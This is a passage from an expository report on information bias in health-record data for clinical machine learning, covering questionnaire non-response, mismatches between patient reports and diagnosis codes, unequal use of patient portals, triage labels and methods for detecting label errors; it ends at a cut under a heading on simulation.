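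Reweighting the answers by age, race or income does not correct this bias. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients are over 65, and 70% improve in each age group. Among younger patients, 75% of those who improved and 50% of those who did not answer the questionnaire. Among older patients, the rates are 45% and 30%. Older patients then provide only 37.5% of the answers, so a developer might give each of their answers a weight of 1.33 and each younger patient's answer a weight of 0.8. But in both age groups, 78% of the patients who answered had improved, so the weighted figure is still 78% instead of the true 70%. Weighting by age would work only if, within each age group, patients who improved and patients who did not were equally likely to answer.

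The bias can also make outcomes look worse than they are, because patients who feel well may see no reason to fill in another form, while those in pain may hope that answering will bring help.

### Who answers

In 2018, Gianfrancesco and colleagues conjectured that patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) come mostly from richer, younger and white patients. They gave the example of a university hospital that builds a model to predict PROMs. The model might not suit a community hospital with mostly poor, minority patients.

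Sylla and colleagues tested who answers with and without help. They followed 2,138 American patients who chose a hip or knee replacement during a clinical trial. A year after the first consultation, each patient received emails with a personal link to the questionnaire that required no password. Staff then telephoned those who had not answered, up to three times, and read the questions aloud if necessary. These shares follow from the published counts:

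| Patients | Number | Answered after emails alone | Answered in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,138 | 32.3% | 81.9% |
| White | 1,934 | 33.2% | 82.4% |
| Black | 130 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| College graduates | 1,024 | 38.1% | 85.5% |
| High school or less | 481 | 23.1% | 77.3% |
| Private insurance | 764 | 34.9% | 82.7% |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | 139 | 20.9% | 69.8% |

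The telephone calls closed most of the gap between Black and White patients. After adjustment for other characteristics, race had no clear effect on whether patients answered at all, but among respondents, Black patients had 40% lower odds than White patients of answering without staff contact. The gap by education narrowed but remained, and age made no difference. The gap by insurance was no longer significant after adjustment, perhaps because Medicaid patients also differed in education and health.

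The calls also provide a rare clue about whether patients' outcomes affect whether they answer. If patients with poor results were avoiding the questionnaire, those who answered only after a call should have had worse scores. Their scores were slightly lower, but no difference was statistically significant. The average knee pain score was 75.8 after staff contact and 77.1 after emails alone, so the emails alone would have given nearly the right average for this group, as they would for the other scores.

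The 18% of patients who never answered may differ from those who did. They had more pain before surgery, and more of them smoked. If 82% of patients respond and 78% of those report an improvement, the true figure for all patients is between 64% and 82%, whatever the others would have said. If only 32% respond, it could be anywhere from 25% to 93%.

#### Race and income

Goodrich, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Sociodemographic Factors on Patient Completion of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, studied 406 patients who had hand surgery at a Detroit health system. Patients could answer online before a visit or on a tablet at the clinic. Only 47% completed every questionnaire, although 89% completed at least one before and one after surgery. Black patients had about half the odds of White patients of completing every questionnaire, but race was no longer significantly associated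 with full completion after adjustment for neighborhood deprivation, age and other factors.

Neighborhood deprivation was still associated with completion, but not in a steady gradient. The clearest shortfall was in moderately deprived areas, where the odds of completing all the questionnaires were 63% lower than in the least deprived areas. The health system had only just introduced the questionnaires in 2020, so some patients may never have received one.

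None of these studies measured income itself. Education, insurance and neighborhood all point in the direction of the conjecture, though not always after adjustment.

#### Age

The evidence on age is mixed. In the Detroit study, each additional year of age lowered the odds of completing every questionnaire by 3%, or by about a quarter over ten years. Older patients also answered less often in a study of cancer clinics and in most of the comparisons in a Swiss study, both described below. But Sylla and colleagues found no effect, possibly because their link needed no password. In *Comparing Patient Self-Reported Symptoms and SNOMED/ICD-10-CM Codes* (Castro, Crookes and colleagues, 2023), respondents were slightly older than the others, with median ages of 53 to 54 against 52.

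#### Language and clinic

Language may matter more than age, though the 2018 conjecture did not mention it. *Predictors for non-response to PROMs across three areas of inpatient rehabilitation* (Basedow, Brupbacher and colleagues, 2026) used national data from 34 Swiss clinics, which offered the questionnaires in German, French and Italian. Among heart patients, 58% of those from countries where none of these is an official language did not answer, compared with 27% of the rest. Nationality is a crude stand-in for language, since many foreign citizens speak German or French well.

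Overall non-response in the Swiss data ranged from 14% for a questionnaire about anxiety and depression to 29% for one about heart disease. Patients who went on to acute care were far more likely not to answer, so the data underrepresent people who were doing badly. The true rates are higher because Basedow and colleagues counted patients as non-responders only if staff had documented that they refused or were unable to answer. They excluded patients whose answers were missing without a recorded reason.

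After the researchers accounted for patients' characteristics, differences between clinics explained 34% to 62% of the remaining variation in the odds of non-response. Some clinics evidently collect answers from patients whom others would miss. As with diagnoses, social groups can therefore have different response rates because they attend different clinics.

Two studies from Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, compare types of clinic. Zeng, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards enhancing the representativeness of patient-reported outcomes collection at community cancer centers*, examined 31,164 patients at two academic and three community radiation clinics. In 2020, 45% of patients at the academic clinics and 38% at the community clinics completed at least one questionnaire. By 2024, the figures were 61% and 59%. Men, older patients, and patients with federal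 insurance or less education answered less often.

This is a weak test of the 2018 example because the patients at these community clinics were mostly white. Education level was also unknown for about a quarter of them, compared with 6% to 8% at the academic clinics, so a developer could not have properly weighted the answers by education.

Castro and colleagues studied about 660,000 annual and new-patient primary care visits between 2019 and 2021. Patients completed a symptom questionnaire, through the patient portal or on a tablet in the waiting room, at 64% of the visits. The rate was 70% at academic medical centers and 72% at community hospitals, so the division that Gianfrancesco and colleagues feared did not appear there, but it was only 56% at community health centers. White patients completed the questionnaire at 66% of visits, Black patients at 53%, and patients who did not speak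 English at 42%.

These studies show which patients are missing, but none of them trained a model on the answers, so they don't show how much a model's predictions would change if everyone answered.

### What patients report and clinicians code

Castro and colleagues also compared patients' answers with the diagnosis and symptom codes from the same visits. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sources agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

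| Symptom | Visits where the patient reported it | Visits with a code | Share of reports with a code | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 11.2% | 17% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Depression | 9.5% | 10.7% | 37% | 0.27 |
| Headaches | 15.0% | 6.2% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Chest pain | 4.0% | 1.8% | 23% | 0.30 |
| Palpitations | 7.0% | 2.4% | 22% | 0.31 |
| Joint pain | 28.5% | 7.7% | 18% | 0.19 |
| Cough | 5.6% | 1.3% | 15% | 0.22 |
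| Sleep disturbance | 21.8% | 7.1% | 15% | 0.13 |
| Dizziness | 7.1% | 1.6% | 14% | 0.20 |
| Shortness of breath | 5.8% | 1.1% | 12% | 0.18 |
| Confusion | 1.8% | 0.9% | 9% | 0.12 |
| Diarrhea | 7.3% | 0.7% | 7% | 0.12 |
| Constipation | 8.9% | 0.7% | 3% | 0.04 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.9% | 0.02% | 2% | 0.04 |

A model trained only on the codes would miss most of these symptoms. If patients' reports are correct, the codes for joint pain have a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of about 96%. By the label-noise formula, a model that learned from those codes would predict a 15% chance of joint pain for a patient whose true chance is 80%. The gap is more serious for suicidal thoughts, since only about one in 50 patients who reported them had a code for them.

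Agreement can be low even when clinicians listen to their patients. A doctor may discuss a headache and describe it in the free-text note, which this comparison did not include, or decide that mild constipation needs no code. Patients' answers are also an imperfect standard. Anxiety was coded more often than it was reported, and only 30% of patients with a code for it reported it that day. Some of the rest probably had a long-standing diagnosis controlled by treatment. In such cases the code and the answer measure different things, and a developer has to choose which one the model should predict.

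Other comparisons also found that clinicians coded far fewer problems than patients reported. In *No date for the PROM*, a study of about 500 primary care patients, 36% to 47% reported a risk of falling, but clinicians coded it for 3% to 4%. Urinary incontinence was reported by 43% to 44% and coded for 4% to 9%.

Prescription records can help identify some patients whom codes miss. *Recording of patients’ mental health and quality of life-related outcomes* (Carreira, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compared questionnaire answers from British women, many of them breast cancer survivors, with their primary care records for the previous two years. Of 118 women whose answers indicated abnormal anxiety, half had a record of taking a drug for anxiety or depression. A phenotype rule that included those drugs would still miss the other half and would wrongly include people who take them for other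 reasons.

### Errors within the answers

A completed questionnaire can still be wrong. Someone who guesses at the meaning of a question gives an answer that looks as valid as any other, and a translated question may be harder to understand than the original or have a slightly different meaning. *Strategies to promote the completion of patient-reported outcome measures* (Nikolovski, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to help Indigenous people and people from other language backgrounds answer, and found only five suitable studies. In one, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients with diabetes said that a widely used questionnaire contained too much medical jargon, and one patient said that speaking would suit them better than writing.

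Sometimes a relative or nurse answers for a patient who is too ill or confused to respond. This proxy can see whether the patient walks to the bathroom but has to infer how much pain the patient feels. Leaving out proxy answers would remove many of the sickest patients, so a developer may do better to keep those answers and record who gave them.

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose two patients' pain falls by the same amount, but one rates it 8 out of 10 before surgery and 4 afterward, while the other avoids high numbers and gives 6 and 4. If a developer defines improvement as a fall of at least 3 points, only the first patient is labeled as improved. If the second patient had rated everything one point too high, as 9 and 5, the fall would still be 4 points and the label would be correct. Using the change in ratings as the label removes a constant difference between people,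 but not a difference in how much of the scale they use. When the rating itself is an input to the model, even a constant difference introduces error.

### Patients' pain as a label for knee X-rays

A patient's own report can also correct a bias in clinicians' measurements. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses as its case study an algorithm that researchers built to reduce a health disparity. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists, and earlier research had suggested causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the standard 0-to-4 X-ray grade was developed decades ago in white British populations and might overlook damage that matters in other people.

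The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, using 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. For each group, they calculated the gap in pain scores that remained among patients with equally severe damage. They measured severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

| Gap in pain score, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Unadjusted | Adjusted for radiologists' grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
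|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's prediction for 43%. This difference could affect who gets surgery. Under a simulated rule that required severe pain and severe damage, replacing the grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study could not show whether those patients would benefit from an operation.

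The network might recognize a patient's race and predict more pain for Black patients on that basis. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that models can detect race from several kinds of medical image. The knee researchers found that their network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it had learned something beyond race. They also trained a version without any Black patients, which could not have learned to associate being Black with pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers attributed the difference to the diversity of the training data, though the networks' ability to recognize race could explain part of it.

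Another objection is that networks exploit irrelevant patterns in images. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health used the same X-ray collection to train models that predicted whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63. Knee X-rays don't show what people eat or drink, so the models must have relied on other clues. One possible clue is the hospital that took the X-ray, which another model identified with over 95% accuracy.

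The knee-pain researchers partly tested for this by training the network on data from four of the five recruitment sites and testing it on the fifth. On average, the network then accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. Clues about the site may have inflated the original result, but they cannot explain most of it. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody knows which features of the knee it used.

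The X-rays and pain scores came from a research study that asked volunteers about their pain at regular visits. The researchers could use data from 87% of the participants. A health system that repeated the work with its own questionnaires might have pain scores for only half of its patients, and the patients without scores would disproportionately be those whose pain the radiologists' grade explains least well.

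## Unequal access to patient portals

Health systems send many questionnaires through patient portals, which patients also use to send messages, enter home readings and correct mistakes in their records. Gianfrancesco and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that patients with low health literacy may be unable to use portals, which would make their records less complete.

### From an offer to an entry in the record

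Before a patient can add anything through a portal, a clinic or insurer has to offer access. The patient then has to activate the account, use it and enter something. As with the steps that lead to a recorded diagnosis, modest gaps multiply. In this invented example, the two groups never differ by more than ten percentage points at any one step:

| Step | Chance in group A | Chance in group B | Share of group A remaining | Share of group B remaining |
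|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered access | 85% | 77% | 85% | 77% |
| Activated the account | 90% | 80% | 77% | 62% |
| Used it this year | 90% | 85% | 69% | 52% |
| Entered data | 30% | 22% | 21% | 12% |

Group B ends up supplying data at little more than half of group A's rate.

*Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) reports that 77% of US adults were offered online access to their records in 2024 and 65% looked at them at least once that year, up from 42% and 25% in 2014. Far fewer added information or corrected errors. According to *How Digitization of Patient Access Empowered Patients*, from ASTP/ONC, the federal office that ran the analysis, 79% of portal users sent a message, 25% added information and 10% corrected an error. About 16% of all adults therefore added information, and 6% or 7% corrected an error. Some of the others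 may have had nothing to add, or a portal that would not let them. The true shares could also be lower, because only 27% of the people invited took the survey, and people who ignore surveys may ignore portals too.

Some groups are less likely both to be offered portal access and to use it. *Patient Factors Associated With the Use of Online Portal Health Information* (Maini, Gilotra and Sadigh, 2025) analyzed the 2022 round of the same survey. After adjustment for other characteristics, college graduates were 7.1 percentage points more likely than other people to report an offer of access, and 6.9 points more likely to use a portal when offers were taken into account. Hispanic people were 6.9 points less likely than others to report an offer, but showed no clear difference in use after adjustment.

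Clinicians may be able to narrow these gaps. In 2024, 87% of people whose clinician encouraged them to use their portal did so, compared with 57% of those who were offered a portal but not encouraged to use it. However, clinicians may mostly encourage the patients they expect to log in.

### Who activates an account

Health systems' own logs don't depend on patients answering a survey. *Insights Into Patient Portal Engagement Leveraging Observational Electronic Health Data* (2026) covers 250,345 patients of a Minnesota health system between 2011 and 2024, all aged 50 or over with at least one chronic condition.

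| Patients | Activated the portal | Logged in for at least one session |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 54% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 71% | 64% |
| Aged 65 and over | 49% | 42% |
| White | 62% | 55% |
| Black | 43% | 40% |

Among English speakers, 55% had a portal session, compared with 38% of Hmong speakers, 28% of Spanish speakers and 21% of Somali speakers. The gaps by age, race and language remained after adjustment. Because the data go back to 2011, the percentages probably understate current use.

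The racial gap in portal use in Minnesota arose because of differences in who activated an account. Among patients who had activated one, about 93% of Black patients and 89% of White patients went on to use it. Helping patients enroll would therefore reduce this gap more than improving the portal's design would.

Among patients with a recorded education level, 53% of those without a diploma and 76% of those whose education ended with high school used the portal, and use was highest among graduates. Only 54% of the whole cohort used it, however, so the many patients with no recorded education level must have been less likely to use it than the rest. A developer who compared only patients with a recorded education level would overestimate how many people portals reach.

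Where patients live explains only part of the difference in portal activation. Streicher (2026), in *Patient Portal Activation Disparities by Ward, Census Tract, and Zip Code*, studied 72,417 neurology patients at two Washington, DC, hospitals up to February 2026, of whom 64.7% had activated the portal. Activation among the city's residents ranged from 48% in one ward to 82% in another and closely followed the wards' education levels. But within wards, 86% to 91% of White patients had activated it, compared with 51% to 64% of Black patients. Weighting patients by neighborhood would leave much of the racial gap.

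The evidence on literacy partly supports the 2018 conjecture. Haessner, Abraham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 studies in *Associations of Health Literacy and eHealth Literacy With Patient Portal Access*. People with lower health literacy (the ability to understand and act on health information) were fairly consistently less likely to gain access to a portal, but findings on general use were mixed. Nine of the ten studies on eHealth literacy, which adds the skills to find and use health information online, found lower portal use among people with less of it. The review counted the direction of results but did not estimate their size, and most of the studies relied on self-reported portal use.

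All general practices in England have had to offer a patient portal since 2015, but this does not show which patients use one. *Prescription Refill Adherence Before and After Patient Portal Registration* (Alturkistani, Beaney and colleagues, 2025) used a large research database of English practice records, which shows when a patient registered for a portal but not whether they used it. A developer working with those data could not tell a weekly user from someone who registered and never returned.

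The 44,141 registered patients in that study all had a chronic condition and a statin prescription, and about equal numbers came from poorer and richer areas. The study included no unregistered patients, so this does not show that registration was equally common in both. Patients also did not become more engaged with their care after registering. The odds that they kept up their statin refills were 16% lower in the year after registering than in the year before, although the drop disappeared when the researchers compared six-month periods.

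### What a portal adds to the record

Patients use portal messages to report symptoms, problems with medicines and personal worries, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* reports that the average American patient in a large national dataset wrote 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025. Portals can also collect home blood pressure and weight readings, questionnaires before a visit, corrections to medication lists, and forms about social needs such as food and housing.

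Patients who do not use the portal depend on a visit or a phone call to update their records. The latest blood pressure reading may be eight months old, the medication list may include a drug the patient has stopped taking, and the fields for food and housing may be blank. As with other missing inputs, a model can treat the blank fields as a sign of good health.

Portal data can also differ in accuracy. In the earlier blood pressure example, the correct slope was steeper for an average of four readings than for a single reading. Suppose portal users send in four home readings and everyone else has one reading from the clinic. A model that is given each patient's average, but not the number of readings behind it, learns a slope between the two correct ones. Its predictions are not extreme enough for portal users and too extreme for everyone else.

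People who avoid the portal do not necessarily phone the clinic more instead. In Minnesota, patients with an active account also tended to have more phone calls and office visits. This makes it hard to tell how much a portal adds, because people in frequent contact with a clinic have more reasons to sign up.

In *Associations between patient portal use and electronic health record (EHR) data timeliness*, Wiley, Blackburn and colleagues (2024) studied patients with type 2 diabetes in two Indiana health systems between 2017 and 2021. They measured the number of days between updates to facts such as weight, hemoglobin A1c and smoking status. The average gap was 111.9 days for portal users, 18% shorter than the 136.7 days for other patients.

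After the researchers adjusted for stable differences between patients and for the year, the estimated effect was only 0.036. The paper describes this figure both as a fall of 3.6 percentage points and as a number of days. If it means 3.6% fewer days, portal use brought updates forward by about five days out of 137. If it means 0.036 days, the difference was less than an hour. Even the small effect may not come from the portal, because the study counted patients as users only if they had received and opened a message from a clinician, and clinicians write more often to patients whose care is active.

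### Who gets a reply

In many health systems, a nurse or medical assistant reads a patient's message first and decides whether to answer it or forward it to the doctor. Mitchell Tang and colleagues studied 3.6 million message threads that 511,020 adults sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham between 2021 and 2023. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor* reports that the intended clinician answered Black patients 3.7 percentage points less often than White patients.

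Intended clinicians replied 32.0% of the time overall, according to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026), so the gap amounts to about 12% fewer replies. The gap remained after adjustment for patients' health, the practice, the clinician and the time of the message. The gap in replies from anyone on the care team was smaller, at 1.1 points.

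The researchers used language software to sort about 990,000 English-language threads into 20 topics and to measure how patients wrote them. They then calculated how much of each gap in replies from the intended clinician the two sets of features accounted for:

| Comparison | Share of gap from content | Share of gap from writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 5.7% | 48.0% |
| High school and college education | 12.7% | 60.5% |
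| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 10.1% | 42.8% |

Greetings and length mattered most for whether the intended clinician answered. That clinician answered 38.7% of messages that opened with the clinician's last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. The rate was 49.7% for threads of at least 200 words and 21.0% for threads of 25 words or fewer.

These percentages do not cleanly separate style from content, so some of the effect attributed to style could be a reasonable response to what patients wrote. The study counted message length as style, but a long message usually contains more clinical facts than a short one. Its twenty topics also cannot distinguish mild from severe chest pain. In addition, the study missed replies by phone, which staff may use for some of the most urgent messages.

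*Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race*, a study at Boston Medical Center, found that white patients made up 21.1% of the sample but received 46.3% of attending physicians' replies. White patients also sent more messages, but response rates still differed by race after adjustment for department and health.

### What a triage model would learn

A health system with too many messages might train a model on these threads to decide which messages a doctor should see. If the label is whether the intended clinician replied, the model learns to predict what triage staff did rather than what patients needed. Suppose two patients describe the same tightness in the chest, one opening with "Dear Dr. Lee" and the other with no greeting. If the rates above held for messages about the same problem, the model would score the first at about 39% and the second at about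 26%. A cutoff of 30% would forward only the first. Deleting race from the inputs would not remove this gap, because the greeting would still be in the text.

This is an inference from how the labels arise. Tang and colleagues warn that AI trained on the same data could perpetuate the bias, but they did not train a triage model.

Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, trained models on labels drawn from clinicians' past replies. A language model read the advice in each reply and placed the patient's message on a six-level scale, from needing emergency care to needing nothing. Advice to go to an emergency department is a better sign of urgency than the fact that a clinician replied. But messages that no clinician answered get no label, so the kinds that staff tend not to forward could be scarce in the training data. The researchers also instructed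 their models to judge urgency by medical content, not tone.

The researchers did not test whether errors varied with race or writing style. They briefly checked for gender differences by having the model choose the more urgent message in pairs written by experts. Their fine-tuned version of MedGemma, a medical language model, was right in 77% of pairs when the more urgent patient was a man and 72% when it was a woman. When the less urgent patient was a man, it was right in 60% of pairs, compared with 75% for a woman. Both differences suggest that the model ranked men too high, but the published counts imply that only five of the 30 test messages involved male patients.

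Language models can also react to writing style even when they weren't trained on biased labels. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models lose accuracy when the same case is written in a patient's own words. It cites earlier work in which typos and colorful language changed models' triage advice. A health system could therefore correct its labels and still have a model that treats patients differently because of how they write.

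### Portals as a remedy

Portals can also make data more complete by combining records from several health systems. *Assessment of health conditions from patient electronic health record portals vs self-reported* (Khera, Sawano and colleagues, 2025) compared records combined this way with questionnaire answers from 1,683 participants in INSPIRE, an American study of people tested for or ill with COVID-19 symptoms.

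| | Portal records | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 27.9% | 16.2% |
| Diabetes | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Heart disease | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| AUC for predicting hospital admission within a year | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The portal figures come from definitions that combined diagnosis codes, drugs, vital signs and laboratory tests. Definitions that used codes alone often missed conditions that participants reported. Records and self-reports each contain conditions that the other lacks, which helps to reconcile the results with those of Zink and colleagues, who found that self-reports filled gaps in the record.

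The higher AUC does not prove that the records described people's health more accurately, because records also reflect how often people seek care. The participants were young (average age 41), and the method works only for people with portal access. Few patients combine their records this way. According to Richwine, 59% of Americans had more than one portal or online record in 2024, but only 7% had used an app to combine them.

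The other argument for wider portal use is that patients can correct their records. For *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* (2025), N'Diaye, Qiao and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and data specialists in South Carolina. Whether a record included a patient's social circumstances depended partly on how comfortable the clinician felt asking about them. One recommendation was to let patients see, add and edit this information. Patients' edits can also introduce errors, for example if someone removes an accurate but stigmatizing entry.

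Even accurate corrections can create a gap in error rates between groups if patients in one group use the portal more. Suppose 20% of medication lists in each of two groups contain an error, and portal users correct half of the errors in their own lists. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second use the portal, the error rate falls to 13% in the first group and 16% in the second. Raising use to 70% in the second group would remove the gap and lower the total number of errors.

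### The missing link to model errors

There is almost no direct evidence that unequal portal access makes a trained model less accurate for some patients. None of these studies compared a prediction model's errors between portal users and similar non-users. The closest evidence is indirect. Zink and colleagues' diabetes model caught fewer recorded cases among people who had trouble getting care, whether or not they had a portal. *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity on prediction model* (2023) found that diabetes models trained on patients with nearly complete records performed worse for patients with incomplete records. Portal use could affect how complete records are, but the Indiana study found only a small effect, so there is little reason to assume that portal use matters much for routine measurements.

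A direct test would link a health system's portal logs to its records and determine the true outcome the same way for portal users and non-users, for instance by giving a random sample of each group a hemoglobin A1c test. Researchers would then train one model with patient-entered portal data and one without, and compare each model's errors between users and non-users with similar health and numbers of visits. They would need roughly 580 true cases in each group to detect an eight-percentage-point difference in the share of cases caught, about the size of the gap that Zink and colleagues found.

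Portal users and non-users would still differ in ways that the records don't capture. Randomly offering some patients help with enrollment would solve that problem, because the patients offered help and those not offered it would be alike on average at the start. Such a trial would need many more patients, since the help would change portal use for only some of them.

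## How to detect information bias in a dataset or model

Developers usually test a model on patients they held back from training. Those patients come from the same records, so their labels contain the same kinds of errors. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts what clinicians record, which can differ from how well it predicts illness.

### Errors shared by the test data

Suppose 200 patients are ill, but the records mark only 120 of them as ill. A model flags 108 of the 120 recorded cases and 20 of the 80 unrecorded ones. A developer who sees only the recorded cases would calculate that the model finds 90% of ill patients (108 of 120), but it actually finds 64% (128 of 200).

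The same errors can make the model look worse on another measure. If it also flags 60 healthy people, 68% of the patients it flags are ill, but the developer calculates 57% because the 20 unrecorded cases count as false alarms.

Fairness measures can mislead in the same way. Suppose these patients are group B, and group A also has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill and 180 of those have their illness recorded.

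| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as ill | 180 | 120 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 162 | 108 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 5 | 20 |
| Share of cases found, according to the records | 90% | 90% |
| True share of cases found | 83.5% | 64% |
| False-alarm rate, according to the records | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| True false-alarm rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |

One common fairness test requires a model to find the same share of cases in each group. This model passes when tested against the recorded labels, although it misses more than twice as many cases in group B. Judged by the same records, it also appears to raise too many false alarms in group B. If a developer raised the cutoff for group B to reduce those false alarms, the model would miss even more cases in that group.

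### Tables of missing data and testing rates

The easiest check requires only the dataset. For each social group within each clinic, the developer tabulates how many visits patients have, how often each input is blank, and how often clinicians order the tests that define the label. The developer separates the clinics because a gap between groups can come entirely from where they receive care.

Comparing the share of tests that come back positive in each group is also useful. Suppose clinicians test 80% of one group and 50% of another, and 10% of the first group's tests are positive, compared with 16% of the second's. Clinicians may be waiting for stronger signs of illness before they test the second group, but the difference doesn't prove this, because the second group could contain more people who are obviously ill.

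These tables do not show which entries are wrong. Albu and colleagues point to software, such as the Data Quality Dashboard, that helps researchers clean their data. Such software can still miss undiagnosed diabetes, because the patient's record can be complete and plausible.

Errors can also enter the data after clinicians have recorded it. The extraction software may copy the hospital's database wrongly, or the researchers' code may misread the copy. Albu and colleagues recommend automated tests for both steps. They also advise against correcting every error, because a correction that suits one group of patients can introduce errors for others, and some corrections can be hard to repeat once the model is in use.

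### Chart review that includes negative records

Chart review can measure how often labels are wrong if reviewers also read charts labeled negative. In group B, 80 of the 880 patients marked as healthy are ill, or 9.1%. In a large dataset with the same proportions, a random sample of 200 negative charts would contain about 18 missed cases. Sampling error would leave the true share of missed cases among negative charts between 5% and 13%. If every recorded case is real, recording sensitivity would then be between 51% and 73%.

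Reviewing a random sample of charts without a recorded diagnosis finds few missed cases when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease and 60% of them have it recorded, only about 0.4% of the charts without the diagnosis belong to patients with the disease, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain one missed case or none. Reviewers can instead read more charts of patients with a warning sign, such as an abnormal test result or a relevant drug.

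Suppose 40 of 10,000 patients marked as negative are ill, and 30 of them are among the 500 with a warning sign. If reviewers read 200 of those 500 charts, they would find about 12 cases, each representing 2.5 patients. They would still have to sample the other 9,500 charts. If they read 200 of those, each case they found would represent 47.5 patients, so finding just one would more than double the estimated number of missed cases.

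Reviewers should not see the label or the model's prediction, since either could influence their judgment. The charts they review can later serve as a validation sample for correcting the model.

### Comparison with outside sources

Chart review misses cases that do not appear in a health system's own records, but registries, insurance claims and surveys can reveal them. Yan used claims to determine how many readmissions were missing from Duke's records, and Gianattasio and colleagues used a national survey to find dementia that no doctor had coded.

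Capture-recapture uses two incomplete sources to estimate how many cases both miss. Suppose a disease registry lists 100 patients from group B, and 60 of them are among the 120 cases in the health records. If the sources miss patients independently, the records catch about 60% of all cases, so the total is about 120/0.6, or 200. The two sources together list 160 people, so both miss about 40.

Independence is often doubtful, because people who rarely see a doctor are likely to be absent from both sources. The estimated total is then too low. Faulty linkage causes the opposite error. If a patient changes her name and the two sources list her as different people, the overlap is undercounted and the estimate is too high.

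### Tests across clinics

A developer with data from several clinics can train a model on all but one, test it on the remaining clinic, and repeat this for each clinic. A drop in performance suggests that the model learned habits specific to the training clinics, though it can also come from a different mix of patients or worse labels at the clinic left out.

Information bias can be present even when a model performs well at every clinic. If all the clinics miss diagnoses in the same kinds of patients, the model will perform equally well at each on the recorded labels. Counting empty fields as healthy can also hide a real decline in performance at a new hospital, as happened with EchoNext-Mini.

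Developers can also train a separate model to predict which clinic or data source a record came from. With two clinics, an AUC near 0.5 means that this model detected no difference between their records. A high AUC may reflect differences in how the clinics record data or in the patients they serve. Developers can narrow down the cause by training the model only on which fields are blank, or by comparing patients of the same age with the same diagnosis.

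Even if the inputs reveal which clinic the data came from, the medical model may not use that information. To find out, a developer can change only a recording detail in a patient's data, such as the marker for a missing test, and see how much the predicted risk changes.

### A metric for comparing labels

Most of these checks need extra data or expert time. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, proposed a metric called AEquity that needs only the dataset. Among patients who share a label, such as "high-risk", it estimates how much data a small neural network would need to learn to compress and reconstruct each demographic group's records. A large difference between groups suggests that the label describes different kinds of patients in each.

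The researchers tested the metric on 1,024 patients from the data that Obermeyer and colleagues used to study cost predictions. When total cost defined high risk, the metric differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients on a logarithmic scale, which means one group needed about 39% more data than the other. When the number of active chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was not statistically significant.

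Using about 3% of the data, the metric therefore singled out the label already known to be biased. But it compares groups with each other, not with the truth. Groups can differ for real medical reasons, and a label that missed the same kinds of patients in both groups could pass.

### Errors in recorded race, ethnicity and language

An audit by group also depends on records of who belongs to which group, and these are often missing or wrong. Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases*, found that race and ethnicity were unknown for 57% of 2.4 million patients in one set of health records. When patients could enter the information themselves, 66% gave answers that did not match the record, though this figure probably includes records with no usable entry. Language fields can also be wrong, for example if a receptionist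 speaks to a patient's bilingual daughter and enters English.

If errors in group membership are unrelated to how well the model works for a patient, they make the gap between two groups look smaller:

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (V_A + V_B - 1),$$

where V is the share of patients recorded in a group who really belong to it.

Suppose a model finds 80% of cases in a majority group and 60% in a minority group. Of 1,000 people with the disease, 900 belong to the majority and 100 to the minority. The records list 5% of the majority and 20% of the minority under the wrong group. The recorded minority then consists of 80 minority patients and 45 majority patients. Although only 5% of majority patients are misclassified, they make up more than a third of the recorded minority. The recorded group is correct for 64% of the patients listed as minority and about 98% of those listed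 as majority. As a result, the measured gap is about 12 percentage points instead of 20.

Excluding patients whose group is unknown can hide more of the information bias, because many of them also have the sparsest records, as Acitores Cortina and colleagues found when they applied their filters.

#### A simulation with uncertain groups

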